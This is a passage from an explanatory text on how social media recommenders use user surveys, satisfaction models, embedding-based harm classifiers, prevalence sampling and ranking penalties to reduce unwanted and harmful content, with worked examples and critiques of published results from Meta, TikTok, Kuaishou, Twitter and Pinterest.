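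Before UTIS, Meta inferred interests with rules of thumb based on engagement. The abstract of the UTIS paper, listed in RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*, says such rules can easily fall into a feedback loop. For example, a user who gets many football videos engages with some of them, and this counts as evidence of an interest in football. Meta compared UTIS with these rules using survey answers.

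| | Earlier rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rule. Out of 1,000 videos, the earlier rule would find about 178 of the 393 real matches and wrongly pick 191 others. UTIS would find 260 and wrongly pick 151. This is a large improvement, but more than a third of the videos UTIS picks are still poor matches by the user's own account.

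Meta added the UTIS score to the final value formula, where a high score modestly boosts a video and a low score demotes it. It also uses UTIS during retrieval to find more candidates that suit the user's interests. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%.

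The change in ratings shows that the predictions work in a live feed, but this is an easy test, since the model learned to predict answers to much the same question. The fall in rule-breaking content is more independent evidence, because Meta didn't train UTIS to find such content, but the fall was only a third of one per cent. Meta's post doesn't give the length of the tests or any margins of error.

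Some judgements vary less from person to person, so a company can ask about fewer items and apply the answers to everyone. Pinterest, where users collect images called Pins, did this for visual quality. According to thenote.app's summary of Pinterest's own account, *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, the company gathered several ratings for each of 5,000 Pins because averaging them reduces the noise from any one rater. It then trained a model to give the better-rated image in each pair a higher score. The model takes an image embedding as input, so it can score new images that nobody has clicked or rated.

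In offline tests the model distinguished higher-quality images from lower-quality ones, and Pinterest now uses it in its main feed, related Pins and search. Zeng, an engineering manager at Pinterest, and his co-authors say the company presents this work as part of a pledge whose first principle is "tuning for wellbeing". Visual quality may help to keep out clickbait, but it is very different from wellbeing, since a beautiful photograph can advertise a crash diet.

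### Calibrating the prediction

A model can put videos in the right order and still give probabilities that are too high or too low. These errors can change the final ranking because the value model adds the prediction to others. In the earlier three-post example, P(worth my time) had a weight of 3, and the recipe ranked above the quarrel. If the model had predicted half the true probability for every post, the weight of 3 would have acted like 1.5, and the quarrel would have ranked above the recipe.

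Yu and colleagues measure the error as

Calibration error = average prediction ÷ actual rate − 1

A value of 0.10 means the predictions are 10% too high on average. To correct this, engineers can group past predictions by size, check how often the event happened in each group, and adjust new predictions to match those rates.

TikTok's model has a separate output for each survey answer of interest, such as "I don't like it" or a complaint that a video is sexual. The ranking adds these outputs to the scores for likes, follows and other behaviour. Each output has its own weight, which can be negative, as X's weight for reports is.

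TikTok's correction for response bias brought predictions of sexual-content complaints from about 15% too high to about 2% too high. Predictions of dislike improved less, from 6% too high to 5% too low. The model did worst on the quarter of users least likely to answer, predicting 74% too few sexual-content complaints from them before the correction and 46% too few after it. These figures come from the few people in that quarter who did answer, so the error for the rest is unknown.

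The system still reduced complaints. After its launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. Any user can report or dislike a video without getting a survey, so the benefit wasn't confined to people who answer surveys.

### A survey about coming back

Bakhshi and colleagues call users' answers about returning to the app for similar posts "retentive relevance". They tested whether such an answer predicts what the user does next. Their baseline model predicted whether someone would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. It used 28 days of past behaviour, the current day's activity, details of the video and the user's demographics. They then added one survey answer at a time to the model.

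| Model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With the answer about returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With the answer about time well spent | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With the answer about interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the answer about returning made a significant difference. Among people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance that they would return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

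This is impressive for one tap on one video, but the video may explain less of the result than it seems to. The question combines returning to the app with wanting similar posts. Someone who already plans to open the app tomorrow may answer "likely" about almost any video, so her answer would predict her return even if the video didn't cause it. In interviews with eight people before the survey, most understood the question as intended and could distinguish it from the other two, but eight interviews can't rule out this explanation.

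To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues built a proxy model, which predicts the answer for any user and video. It counts "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and it leaves out neutral answers, which had made it less able to tell the two apart. The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. As with UTIS, the inputs include predictions of engagement, but there are also signs of negative feedback. The ranking then adjusts each video's score according to that probability, p:

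- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, the score stays the same.

With β = 0.5, for example, a video with p = 0.30 loses 0.04 and one with p = 0.10 loses 0.14. The designers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would be ones the user meant to come back for. They accepted more mistakes at the lower threshold, where the target was 60%, so up to 40% of demoted videos may be ones that would have brought the user back.

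A 14-day A/B test compared the adjusted ranking with the original.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper describes these changes both as percentages and as percentage points. Percentages are more plausible, since sessions per user is not measured in percent.

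The survey was about returning to the app, but it had only a tiny effect on how often users returned. They opened the app about one extra time for every 3,300, and the margin of error extends almost to no increase at all. The fall in complaints was many times larger. A model of whether people want to return therefore seems fairly good at finding videos they would rather not have seen, even though Meta built it for another purpose.

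### Satisfaction as a training reward

In the systems above, the predicted answer adjusts a separate model's score. Predicted satisfaction can also help train the main model. Zhang and colleagues borrow this idea from language model training, where people judge a sample of outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions guide the language model's training.

Their method, SAQRec, works in stages:

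1. One model estimates the chance of getting a questionnaire answer for each user and video.
2. A satisfaction model learns from the answers, weighted by the inverse of that chance. It uses embeddings from an existing recommender and keeps them fixed, so the few answers don't have to teach it who resembles whom.
3. The satisfaction model fills in a score for every view without an answer.
4. The main recommender learns to predict both the user's clicks and these filled-in scores.

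The satisfaction model also sorts each user's past clicks into groups, from most to least satisfying, because people often click on things that disappoint them. The recommender can then give the groups different weights when it estimates what the user likes.

The comparison with a reward model is a little loose, because the main recommender learns to reproduce the satisfaction scores and doesn't search for recommendations that maximise them. The method also depends heavily on estimated scores. In the commercial dataset, questionnaire answers covered about 1% of interactions, so a model estimated nearly all the satisfaction scores, and any bias in that model would spread to the recommender. Later in training, the recommender's own satisfaction predictions partly replace these estimates, which helps only if the predictions are more accurate.

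In offline tests, SAQRec put the video that the user clicked next at the top of 100 candidates 36.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% without its correction for selection bias. These tests show that satisfaction data helps to predict clicks, but that is weak support for a method meant to look beyond clicks. A seven-day test on Kuaishou gives somewhat better evidence, as users watched for longer and the ratio of positive to negative feedback rose.

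Li and colleagues object that a satisfaction model trained in advance can't keep up with new survey answers. Their system, also for Kuaishou, learns from answers as they arrive. Behavioural data is so much more plentiful that it would swamp the survey data in a shared model, so they give the survey data a small set of parameters of its own. Behaviour updates the main parameters and survey answers update the small set. Each part can use the other's output but can't change it.

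Another step transfers what the survey part has learned to the main ranking. Take two videos, one that satisfied the user and one that didn't. For each part of the system, define the margin as the logarithm of its score for the satisfying video minus the logarithm of its score for the other. The main model then receives the penalty

Penalty = −log σ(β × (main model's margin − survey part's margin))

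where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The penalty is large when the survey part favours the satisfying video more strongly than the main model does, which pushes the main model to catch up. This adapts direct preference optimisation, another method from language models, which normally compares a model with a frozen copy. Here the comparison is with the survey part, which keeps learning.

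Li and colleagues tested their system offline on pairs of videos with questionnaire answers, which is closer to the stated aim than predicting clicks. The system ranked the videos about 3% better than SAQRec did. They then ran a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both, so satisfaction and use went up together, as they did for UTIS and SAQRec.

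### What the answers measure

Interest and an intention to return are different from wellbeing. If a viewer with an eating disorder truthfully says that an extreme diet video matches her interests "a great deal" and that she is "very likely" to come back for more, UTIS and the retentive-relevance model will learn to show such videos to her and to people like her.

The three-way comparison at Meta also shows how a company's priorities can decide which question it keeps. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to asking for a considered judgement, but it did not improve predictions of who would return, which gives a company that wants people to return a reason to drop it. The same result might be a reason to keep the question for users' sake, because a measure that mostly duplicates return data can't identify the visits that people regret. In the two-minds model of Kleinberg and colleagues,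 a user may keep coming back to a feed that gives her no net benefit.

Companies often report that satisfaction and use rise together. Meta says every use of UTIS it deployed improved its main retention measure. Yu and colleagues found that the share of TikTok users who say they liked a video correlates strongly with the app's number of daily users. In a passage quoted by Social Media Today, a guide to signals other than engagement recommends item-level surveys partly because they can raise retention further. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* attributes the guide to Pinterest, UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute.

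These findings are encouraging, since a company has little reason to resist a change that pleases users and keeps them. But the findings come from companies that choose what to launch and what to publish. Suppose a company tests ten survey-based rankings that all make users more satisfied, and six raise use while four lower it. If the company launches and writes about only the six, outsiders will see satisfaction and use rise together every time. The published tests show that satisfaction and use can rise together, but not how often they do.

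The tests are also short. Bakhshi and colleagues' 2025 preprint claimed to capture "longer term user intentions", but the peer-reviewed version drops that phrase and says that next-day predictions and a 14-day test don't establish longer-run value for users.

Questions about single videos also can't capture Ruth's regret about the evening as a whole. Bakhshi and colleagues suggest surveys about whole sessions, which could. But each session would produce one answer for dozens of clips, and the model would have to infer which clip, if any, made the session too long.

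## Finding unwanted and harmful content with models built for other purposes

A model that predicts survey answers will miss a crash-diet video if the viewer says she loves it. Finding such videos requires labels from someone else, such as a clinician or a trained moderator. These labels are expensive, and a company may have only a few thousand for billions of posts. But its recommender already has embeddings for most posts, learned from huge numbers of clicks, follows and shares. If those embeddings contain information about harm, a few thousand labels may be enough to extract it.

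### Why viewing records might contain signs of harm

Suppose a video called "What I eat in a day" shows a teenager eating an apple and a rice cake. A program that looks for banned words won't flag it. But the people who watched it to the end also watched videos about five-day fasts and hiding meals from parents, which moderators have already labelled as harmful. Embeddings place items with similar audiences close together, so the new video ends up near the labelled ones. Similarly, if the people who hide gory clips also hide a new video, that video is probably gory, even if none of them gave a reason.

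A classifier that uses only a recommender's embeddings can separate harmful items from harmless ones only if people respond to them differently. A woman who has recovered from an eating disorder might post a video about learning to eat again, and the people who watch crash-diet videos might watch hers just as closely. Her video would then have nearly the same embedding as the crash-diet videos, and the classifier couldn't tell them apart. Hiding her video by mistake could deprive viewers of something that helps them.

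### One set of embeddings, two classifiers

Engineers can test whether an embedding contains a piece of information with a linear probe. They freeze the embedding, keeping it fixed as SAQRec does, and fit a logistic regression on top of it:

P(label) = σ(w · v + b)

Here v is the item's embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

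−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over the labelled items, p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 for items that have the label and 0 for the rest. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. The item embeddings that Gurukar, Pancha and colleagues, in *MultiBiSage*, describe for Pinterest have 256 numbers, so a probe on them would have only 257 values to learn. A large network trained from scratch on a few thousand examples might simply memorise them.

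In the invented example below, each video has an embedding of two numbers, learned from viewing records. One probe, trained on labels from eating-disorder specialists, has w = (8, 0) and b = −5. The other, trained on presses of "not interested", has w = (0, 6) and b = −4.

| Video | Embedding | P(specialists call it harmful) | P("not interested") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
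| Crash diet | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Gory accident | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The two probes use the same embeddings and differ only in their labels. A probe trained on "not interested" detects displeasure, so it will not flag the crash diet. Training on the specialists' labels instead produces something closer to a detector of harm, although it will repeat any mistakes the specialists make. An embedding learned for recommendation can therefore serve either purpose if it contains the relevant information, which needs to be tested on real embeddings.

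### Twitter's test on offensive tweets

El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, tested this directly at Twitter. They represented the site as a network with more than a billion nodes, such as users, tweets and ads, and more than a hundred billion links, such as follows, replies and clicks. Each node has an embedding, θ, and so does each type of link. The score for a link of type r from node s to node t is

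f(s, r, t) = (θ_s + θ_r) · θ_t

For example, s could be a user, r could be "follows" and t could be the account they follow. Training raises the scores of real links and lowers those of fake ones, which the researchers made by replacing one end of a real link with a random node of the same kind. This training didn't require anyone to label tweets as offensive.

The researchers then froze the embeddings and used them as inputs to models for other tasks. In live tests of advertising models, the embeddings reduced the cost per conversion (a purchase or other action that the advertiser wants) by 10.3%. They also helped suggest accounts to follow. The first ten suggestions included 0.58% of the relevant accounts when each user had one embedding, and 3.70% when each user had several for different interests.

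To detect offensive tweets, the researchers used BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, to turn each tweet's text into a vector. They appended the embedding of the tweet's author and trained a linear probe on the combination. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of tweets in the collection that are offensive.

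| | General language model (RoBERTa) | BERTweet | BERTweet with author embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.412 | 0.469 | 0.516 |
| Second collection | 0.688 | 0.727 | 0.717 |

Adding the author embedding improved the score by 10% in the first collection. (The paper gives 9.09%, apparently because it divides the gain by the new score instead of the old one.) In the second collection the score fell slightly, which El-Kishky and colleagues attribute to that collection's very high proportion of offensive tweets. They give no margins of error, so the small fall may be noise. The first result suggests that follows and replies can reveal something about abuse that the text doesn't, but replacing the general language model with BERTweet produced a larger gain.

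The added embedding describes the author, so the same joke would get a different score depending on who posted it. This can help, because a phrase that is friendly in one community may be a threat in another. It can also count unfairly against an author whose followers happen to resemble those of abusive accounts. El-Kishky and colleagues call these experiments "purely academic" and say Twitter wasn't using the embeddings to detect offensive content.

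A live detector would also have to keep working after the embeddings are retrained, which they need to be regularly as people's behaviour changes. Retraining from random values would move every vector, so the weights of an existing probe would no longer fit. Twitter avoided most of this movement by starting each new version from the previous version's values.

### Pinterest's safety classifiers

Pinterest has used embeddings in live safety systems. Gurukar and colleagues explain that the company's main Pin embeddings combine content with behaviour. Each embedding draws on a Pin's image and text and on the features of related Pins, which the system finds through a network linking Pins to the boards where users save them. Training moves the embeddings of two Pins closer together when a user who interacted with one then interacted with the other as a recommendation. Pinterest uses the embeddings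 in models for recommendation, search, advertising and spam detection.

VentureBeat describes Pinterest's models for detecting content that breaks its rules, which were trained on millions of Pins that people had reviewed. One model uses only embeddings and can score whole boards as well as single Pins. Pinterest combines the embeddings of the Pins most recently saved to a board into one vector and gives it to the model as if the board were a Pin. Pinterest can therefore find harmful boards without labelling any. This method suits boards that keep to one theme. It would probably miss two self-harm images on a board with forty cake recipes, because the recipes would dominate the combined vector.

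Pinterest says reports of rule-breaking content per view fell by 52% after it introduced these technologies in autumn 2019, and that reports of self-harm content fell by 80% from April 2019. But changes other than the classifiers might have reduced reports. Fortune (2019) reported that Pinterest had broadened its self-harm policy that year, on advice from the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, and had given itself more control over which posts to remove or hide. According to VentureBeat, the company also blocked anti-vaccination content, banned political ads, introduced a search feature for people seeking mental health support and began to favour positive content in its ranking.

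Reports are also a poor measure of what people see. Farooq, Manickavasagam and Dobi (2025), in *How Pinterest Built a Real‑Time Radar for Violative Content using AI*, point out that stigma discourages people from reporting self-harm content and that people who seek harmful content don't report it. Suppose self-harm images get 10,000 views a day, 9,000 of them from people who went looking for them. If those people report nothing and everyone else reports 5% of what they see, there are 50 reports a day. The feed then gets better at predicting who wants such images and shows them to other people only 200 times a day, which reduces reports to 10. Reports have fallen by 80% but views have fallen by only 8%, and the people most at risk see as many of the images as before.

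### Judging a video by what it shows

A model that examines the video itself can help with videos that nobody has watched, unlike embeddings based purely on behaviour. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, studied whether such a model can predict viewers' reactions. Paid online workers watched 61,046 clips, each about 14 seconds long and without sound, and chose from 27 emotions the ones that each clip evoked most strongly. An average of 13 people rated each clip. For 26,670 of the clips, workers also judged which clip in a pair was more pleasant.

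The researchers trained a model to give each clip a score, f, so that σ(f(A) − f(B)) matched the workers' choices between clips A and B. They first trained some versions to recognise human actions in Kinetics, a large collection of videos.

| | Pairs in the right order | Whole lists in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 17% |
| No practice on actions | 63.4% | 26.7% |
| After learning to recognise actions | 86.7% | 44.6% |

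This is good evidence that a model built for one purpose can help with another. Recognising that a person is falling off a roof apparently provides most of the information needed to predict that the clip is unpleasant. The emotion ratings were informative too. A simple classifier using people's ratings for all 27 emotions put 89.6% of the pairs in the right order, while one using only the ratings for joy got 51% right, barely better than guessing.

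Ordering lists of three or four clips is closer to what a feed has to do. If the model's mistakes on neighbouring pairs were independent, getting 86.7% of pairs right would mean ordering about 75% of three-clip lists correctly. The actual figure of 44.6% suggests that the comparisons within lists were harder. A feed orders hundreds of videos, many of which will be about equally pleasant.

The pairs were also unusually easy, because Mazeika and colleagues kept only those on which at least 8 of 9 workers agreed. A model can do well on such pairs by learning what nearly everyone prefers, but a model that ranks a personal feed also has to predict where people differ, such as whether a particular user would enjoy a heavy-metal concert. The researchers discourage companies from deploying models based on this data, partly because the workers may not represent other cultures.

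They treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing, following a philosophical tradition that identifies wellbeing with pleasant experience. Even on that view, one has to weigh the pleasure of a 14-second clip against how the viewer feels later.

These models date from 2022. Companies can now use general-purpose multimodal language models, which take images and text together. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses them to label content. The model receives a Pin's image or video frames, the accompanying text and a description of the policy that specialists have reviewed. It returns a label, a short reason and a level of confidence.

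In Pinterest's internal tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5%. The process was about 15 times faster than human review and cost less than a tenth as much. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes the benchmark for such comparisons, a "golden set" of content that specialists have labelled. Before relying on a new model, Pinterest checks it against specialists' labels, since models can differ widely in how much rule-breaking content they find.

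These results are impressive, but the language model judges whether a Pin breaks a written rule, which is a different task from predicting how a viewer will feel. A company can write a rule against images that glorify starvation. A video of a small salad breaks no rule, but it may still make a viewer feel worse if it is the fortieth such video they have seen that day.

### Why most alarms can be false

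Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when harmful content is rare. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million are harmful, and a classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 harmful posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged posts are harmful.

| Share of harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are harmful |
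|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Detecting all 1,000 harmful posts instead of 900 would raise the share in the first row only from 8% to 9%, so reducing false alarms matters much more. A company can do this by having reviewers check the 10,890 flagged posts. Suppose they recognise 95% of the harmful posts and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones. They would flag 855 harmful posts and about 200 harmless ones, so about 81% of the posts flagged by both the classifier and the reviewers would be harmful. This estimate is optimistic, because harmless posts that the classifier misjudged are likely to be harder for reviewers to judge too.

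The share of flagged posts that are harmful also depends on whose feed the classifier examines. In the feed of someone who often watches extreme diet videos, perhaps 50 posts in 1,000 are harmful. The original classifier would find 45 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the 950 harmless posts, so about 83% of the posts it flagged would be harmful. The real figure would probably be lower, because the harmless posts in that feed include cookery and recovery videos that resemble the harmful ones. Still, a classifier that is nearly useless across a whole site may be fairly reliable in the feeds of people who see the most harmful content.

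A company can tolerate more false alarms if it moves flagged posts down a few places than if it deletes them, because the author of a harmless post loses less.

### Counting what people saw

Since reports can't show how much harmful content users see, Pinterest now estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks a given rule. If post j gets C_j views in a day, and Y_j is 1 when the post breaks the rule and 0 when it doesn't, then

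Prevalence = Σ C_j Y_j ÷ Σ C_j

A post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as a post with one view. Farooq and colleagues say that Pinterest could previously run large studies of this kind only about every six months, because people had to label all the content. A language model now does most of the labelling, so Pinterest can measure prevalence every day.

A random sample would contain very few violations, so Pinterest uses the risk scores from its existing safety models to decide what to sample. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, much as companies correct for uneven response rates in surveys. Suppose that 1,000 of a day's million views go to rule-breaking content, and that the safety models rate 10,000 views as risky, including 800 of the 1,000 violations. A random sample of 10,000 views would find about 10 violations. If Pinterest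 instead sampled 1,000 of the risky views and 9,000 of the others, it would find about 82.

| | Risky views | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Sampled | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Violations found | 80 | 2 |
| Weight of each | 10 | 110 |
| Estimated violations | 800 | 220 |

The estimate is 1,020 violations, or 0.10% of views, which is very close to the true figure. It is based on 82 violations instead of about 10, so it will usually be more precise. In Pinterest's system, using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. The method doesn't require accurate risk scores. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse in a simulation, the estimates were still right on average, but the margin of error grew by 63%.

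False alarms are a bigger problem. If the classifier from the base-rate example did the labelling, it would measure a prevalence of 1.089% when the truth was 0.1%, nearly 11 times too high. Pinterest can correct for such errors with a formula from epidemiology:

True prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

where r is the share of violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless content that it wrongly flags. Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But if the company believed that f was 1.05% instead of 1%, it would get 0.04%, and if it believed that f was 1.1%, it would get a negative number. Pinterest therefore designs its instructions to the language model mainly to keep false alarms rare. When prevalence seems to jump, it labels the same sample again and has specialists check the posts that influenced the result most. The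 specialists find that false alarms are rarely innocent content and tend to be close to the line.

When people see a violation very rarely, even a large sample may not be enough, and Meta says it can then estimate only an upper limit on prevalence. Companies also can't afford to label fresh samples for every group in every A/B test. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method for Pinterest. The company uses one labelled sample to estimate how often content with a given risk score breaks the rule, then applies those rates to everything people in the test saw.

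Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. This is a good reason not to treat Pinterest's earlier falls in reports as falls in exposure, though it doesn't prove that they were misleading. Outsiders can't check how much exposure has changed, because Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential.

Prevalence also ignores how views are spread across people. A thousand views of self-harm content could come from 1,000 people seeing one image each or 10 people seeing 100 each, and the second case is probably more dangerous. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring "user reach", the share of users who saw at least one violation, but this would be 100 times lower in the second case, making it look better than the first.

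### When people like what may harm them

Displeasure can help to find harmful content if people dislike what harms them. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) helps to examine this by combining people's preferences with content warnings. One dataset combines about 23 million film ratings from MovieLens with votes from Does the Dog Die?, a site where people record whether films contain things such as animal deaths or needles. The other combines about 46 million likes on Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site, with warnings based on tags that the site's users added. The average story had about 150 likes. The table compares works with and without a warning.

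| Warning | Difference |
|---|---|
| Films: blood or gore | −0.15 stars |
| Films: kidnapping | −0.15 stars |
| Films: alcohol abuse | +0.06 stars |
| Films: sad ending | +0.05 stars |
| Fan fiction: death | −40 likes |
| Fan fiction: blood or gore | −23 likes |
| Fan fiction: sexual abuse | +19 likes |
| Fan fiction: abuse | +24 likes |
| Fan fiction: pornography | +35 likes |

A model that predicted likes would learn that gore tends to put people off, so its predictions might help someone avoid gore. It would also learn that abuse in fan fiction tends to attract likes. These are averages, and other features of the works may explain some of the differences. A content warning also doesn't mean that a story is harmful, since many people choose such stories and come to no harm. But a ranking based on what most readers like would badly serve a reader who has survived abuse and doesn't want to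 read about it. She would need a filter fitted to her own preferences.

Kovacs and colleagues also tested whether recommenders trained only on ratings or likes push people towards works with warnings. They defined amplification as

Amplification = (share of recommendations with the warning ÷ share of the user's history with it) − 1

If 10% of the films in a person's history and 8% of their recommendations contain gore, the amplification is −20%. In both datasets, the personalised recommender amplified warnings less on average than random recommendations or a list of popular works. This is some evidence that personalisation doesn't always lead to more extreme content.

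However, the recommenders predicted users' tastes poorly. The researchers tested accuracy on a tenth of the fan-fiction stories by holding back stories that users were known to have liked. Only about 4 in every 10,000 of the personalised system's top-ten recommendations were stories held back for that user. Recommending the most popular stories did slightly better. A commercial feed that predicts people's tastes far more accurately might also be better at finding the sensitive content they are drawn to.

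Pinterest faces a similar problem with what its researchers call "slop", low-quality or borderline content that doesn't clearly break a rule. Their examples include racy images, AI-generated images with misleading links and medical misinformation. In 2025, Ordorica, Kiyantseva and colleagues, in *Detection and Measurement of Near-Policy-Violating Content in Online Platforms*, proposed a way to find slop without labelled examples. They start with the Pins that set off the largest number of existing detectors, such as those for gruesome or racy images, and average their embeddings to get a central point, μ. They then count any Pin as slop if its embedding, φ, is close enough to that point:

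‖φ − μ‖ ≤ α

The radius α controls how much the method catches. The method needs few resources and finds content that the detectors miss, but Ordorica and colleagues don't report its accuracy. Because it uses a single central point, it works best for content that forms one compact group. Racy photographs and false cancer cures may have very different embeddings, and a radius large enough to include both could also include a lot of harmless content.

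The researchers also want to know which users like slop. Few people save Pins on any given day, and even fewer hide or report them, so the researchers estimate a user's affinity from views:

Affinity = share of views that were slop × log(1 + total views)

With logarithms to base 10, someone who saw 30 slop Pins out of 100 gets a score of 0.60, and someone who saw 3,000 out of 10,000 gets 1.20, because the larger sample is more reliable. These scores overlapped by about 90% with scores based on what people saved. However, scores based on views may reflect what the system showed people rather than what they like. Ordorica and colleagues reply that over 70% of views on Pinterest come from searches and from Pins related to one that the user has opened, so views mostly reflect the user's own choices. That is a fair answer for most views, but the concern still applies to the remaining nearly 30%.

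They conclude that slop calls for personalisation instead of removal, so that people who enjoy it can still see it. That is reasonable for strange AI-generated pictures but a bad policy for medical misinformation. Someone who keeps searching for and saving false cancer cures would have a high affinity score and also be among the people most likely to be harmed. To protect that person, Pinterest would need labels from people who know whether the cures work.

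## Lowering exposure in the ranking

Once a model has estimated how likely each post is to harm a particular user, the company can remove the risky posts, lower their scores, limit how much risk a feed contains, or plan a long series of recommendations together.

### Four uses of a harm score

In the rules below, V is a post's score from the value model and h is the predicted probability that the post is harmful to this user. The designers choose the threshold τ, the weight w and the cap α.

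| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Filter | Show a post only if h < τ |
| Penalty | Rank posts by V − w × h |
| Cap | Choose the k posts with the highest total V whose average h is at most α |
| Sequence planning | Maximise the sum of V − w × h over many visits, allowing for how each post changes the user's tastes |

X's negative weight for predicted reports is a penalty of this kind.

In an invented example, an app has three places to fill for someone who watches a lot of diet videos. One candidate is a recovery story about learning to eat again after an eating disorder. The story is harmless, so the model's estimate of its risk is already too high.

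| Post | V | h |
|---|---|---|
| Crash diet | 10 | 0.60 |
| Recovery story | 8 | 0.40 |
| Salad recipe | 7 | 0.10 |
| Football clip | 5 | 0 |
| Friend's photo | 4 | 0 |

With no protection, the user sees the crash diet, the recovery story and the salad. The next table shows the results of a filter that removes posts at 0.5 or above, a penalty with a weight of 8, and a cap of 0.2. The last two columns each show the results after changing one prediction.

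| Method | Predictions as above | Recovery story at 0.55 | Crash diet at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Recovery story, salad, football | Salad, football, photo | Crash diet, recovery story, salad |
| Penalty | Salad, crash diet, football | Salad, crash diet, football | Crash diet, salad, football |
| Cap | Recovery story, salad, football | Crash diet, football, photo | Crash diet, salad, football |

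A filter either removes a post or leaves its rank unchanged, so an error near the threshold can remove the recovery story or let the crash diet reach the top of the feed. Errors about recovery stories are likely because, as Ekstrand and colleagues warn, recommenders may associate these stories with content that promotes eating disorders. One response is to remove only posts the model scores as almost certainly harmful. *SIRF* (2026) describes a model for industrial content control that uses very conservative thresholds for automatic action, since a mistake may penalise an innocent user. Such thresholds also leave more harmful content up.

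With a penalty, a small error in h has a small effect on a post's score. Here, an error of 0.1 changes the score by 0.8 points. But high engagement can offset the penalty on a harmful post, as it does for the crash diet. In this example, no weight keeps the recovery story in the top three and excludes the crash diet, because the recovery story drops out at a weight of 7.5 and the crash diet only at 10.

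With a cap, a mistake about one post can change which others appear. When an overestimate of risk raises the harmless recovery story's h to 0.55, the feed no longer has room for both it and the salad. The most valuable combination that the cap still allows includes the crash diet, which is harmful and uses up the whole allowance.

Sequence planning also requires predicting how each post will change what the user wants. If the prediction is wrong, the plan can steer someone towards harmful content over months, even though each recommendation looks safe.

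### Conformal risk control

All of these methods work badly if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, avoids this problem by using a model's scores only to decide which items to drop first. It sets the threshold according to how often users objected to the items that remained.

In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) applied the method to unwanted videos. Their data covers a month of viewing on Kuaishou in 2022 and includes when users flagged a video by pressing "do not recommend" or "report". Kuaishou showed about 8% of the users they studied a video that the user had already flagged. Users watched about the same share of a flagged video as of other videos, so viewing time alone would not have identified the unwanted ones.

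The method has four steps:

1. Define the loss for a user as the share of recommended videos that the user flags. One flagged video in a list of 20 gives a loss of 0.05.
2. Set aside a calibration set, which is data on n users that played no part in training the recommender. For each possible threshold τ, build every user's list from the videos that score at least τ, and average the losses. The result is the measured risk, R(τ).
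3. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the bound below.
4. Apply that threshold to new recommendations.

The bound is

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

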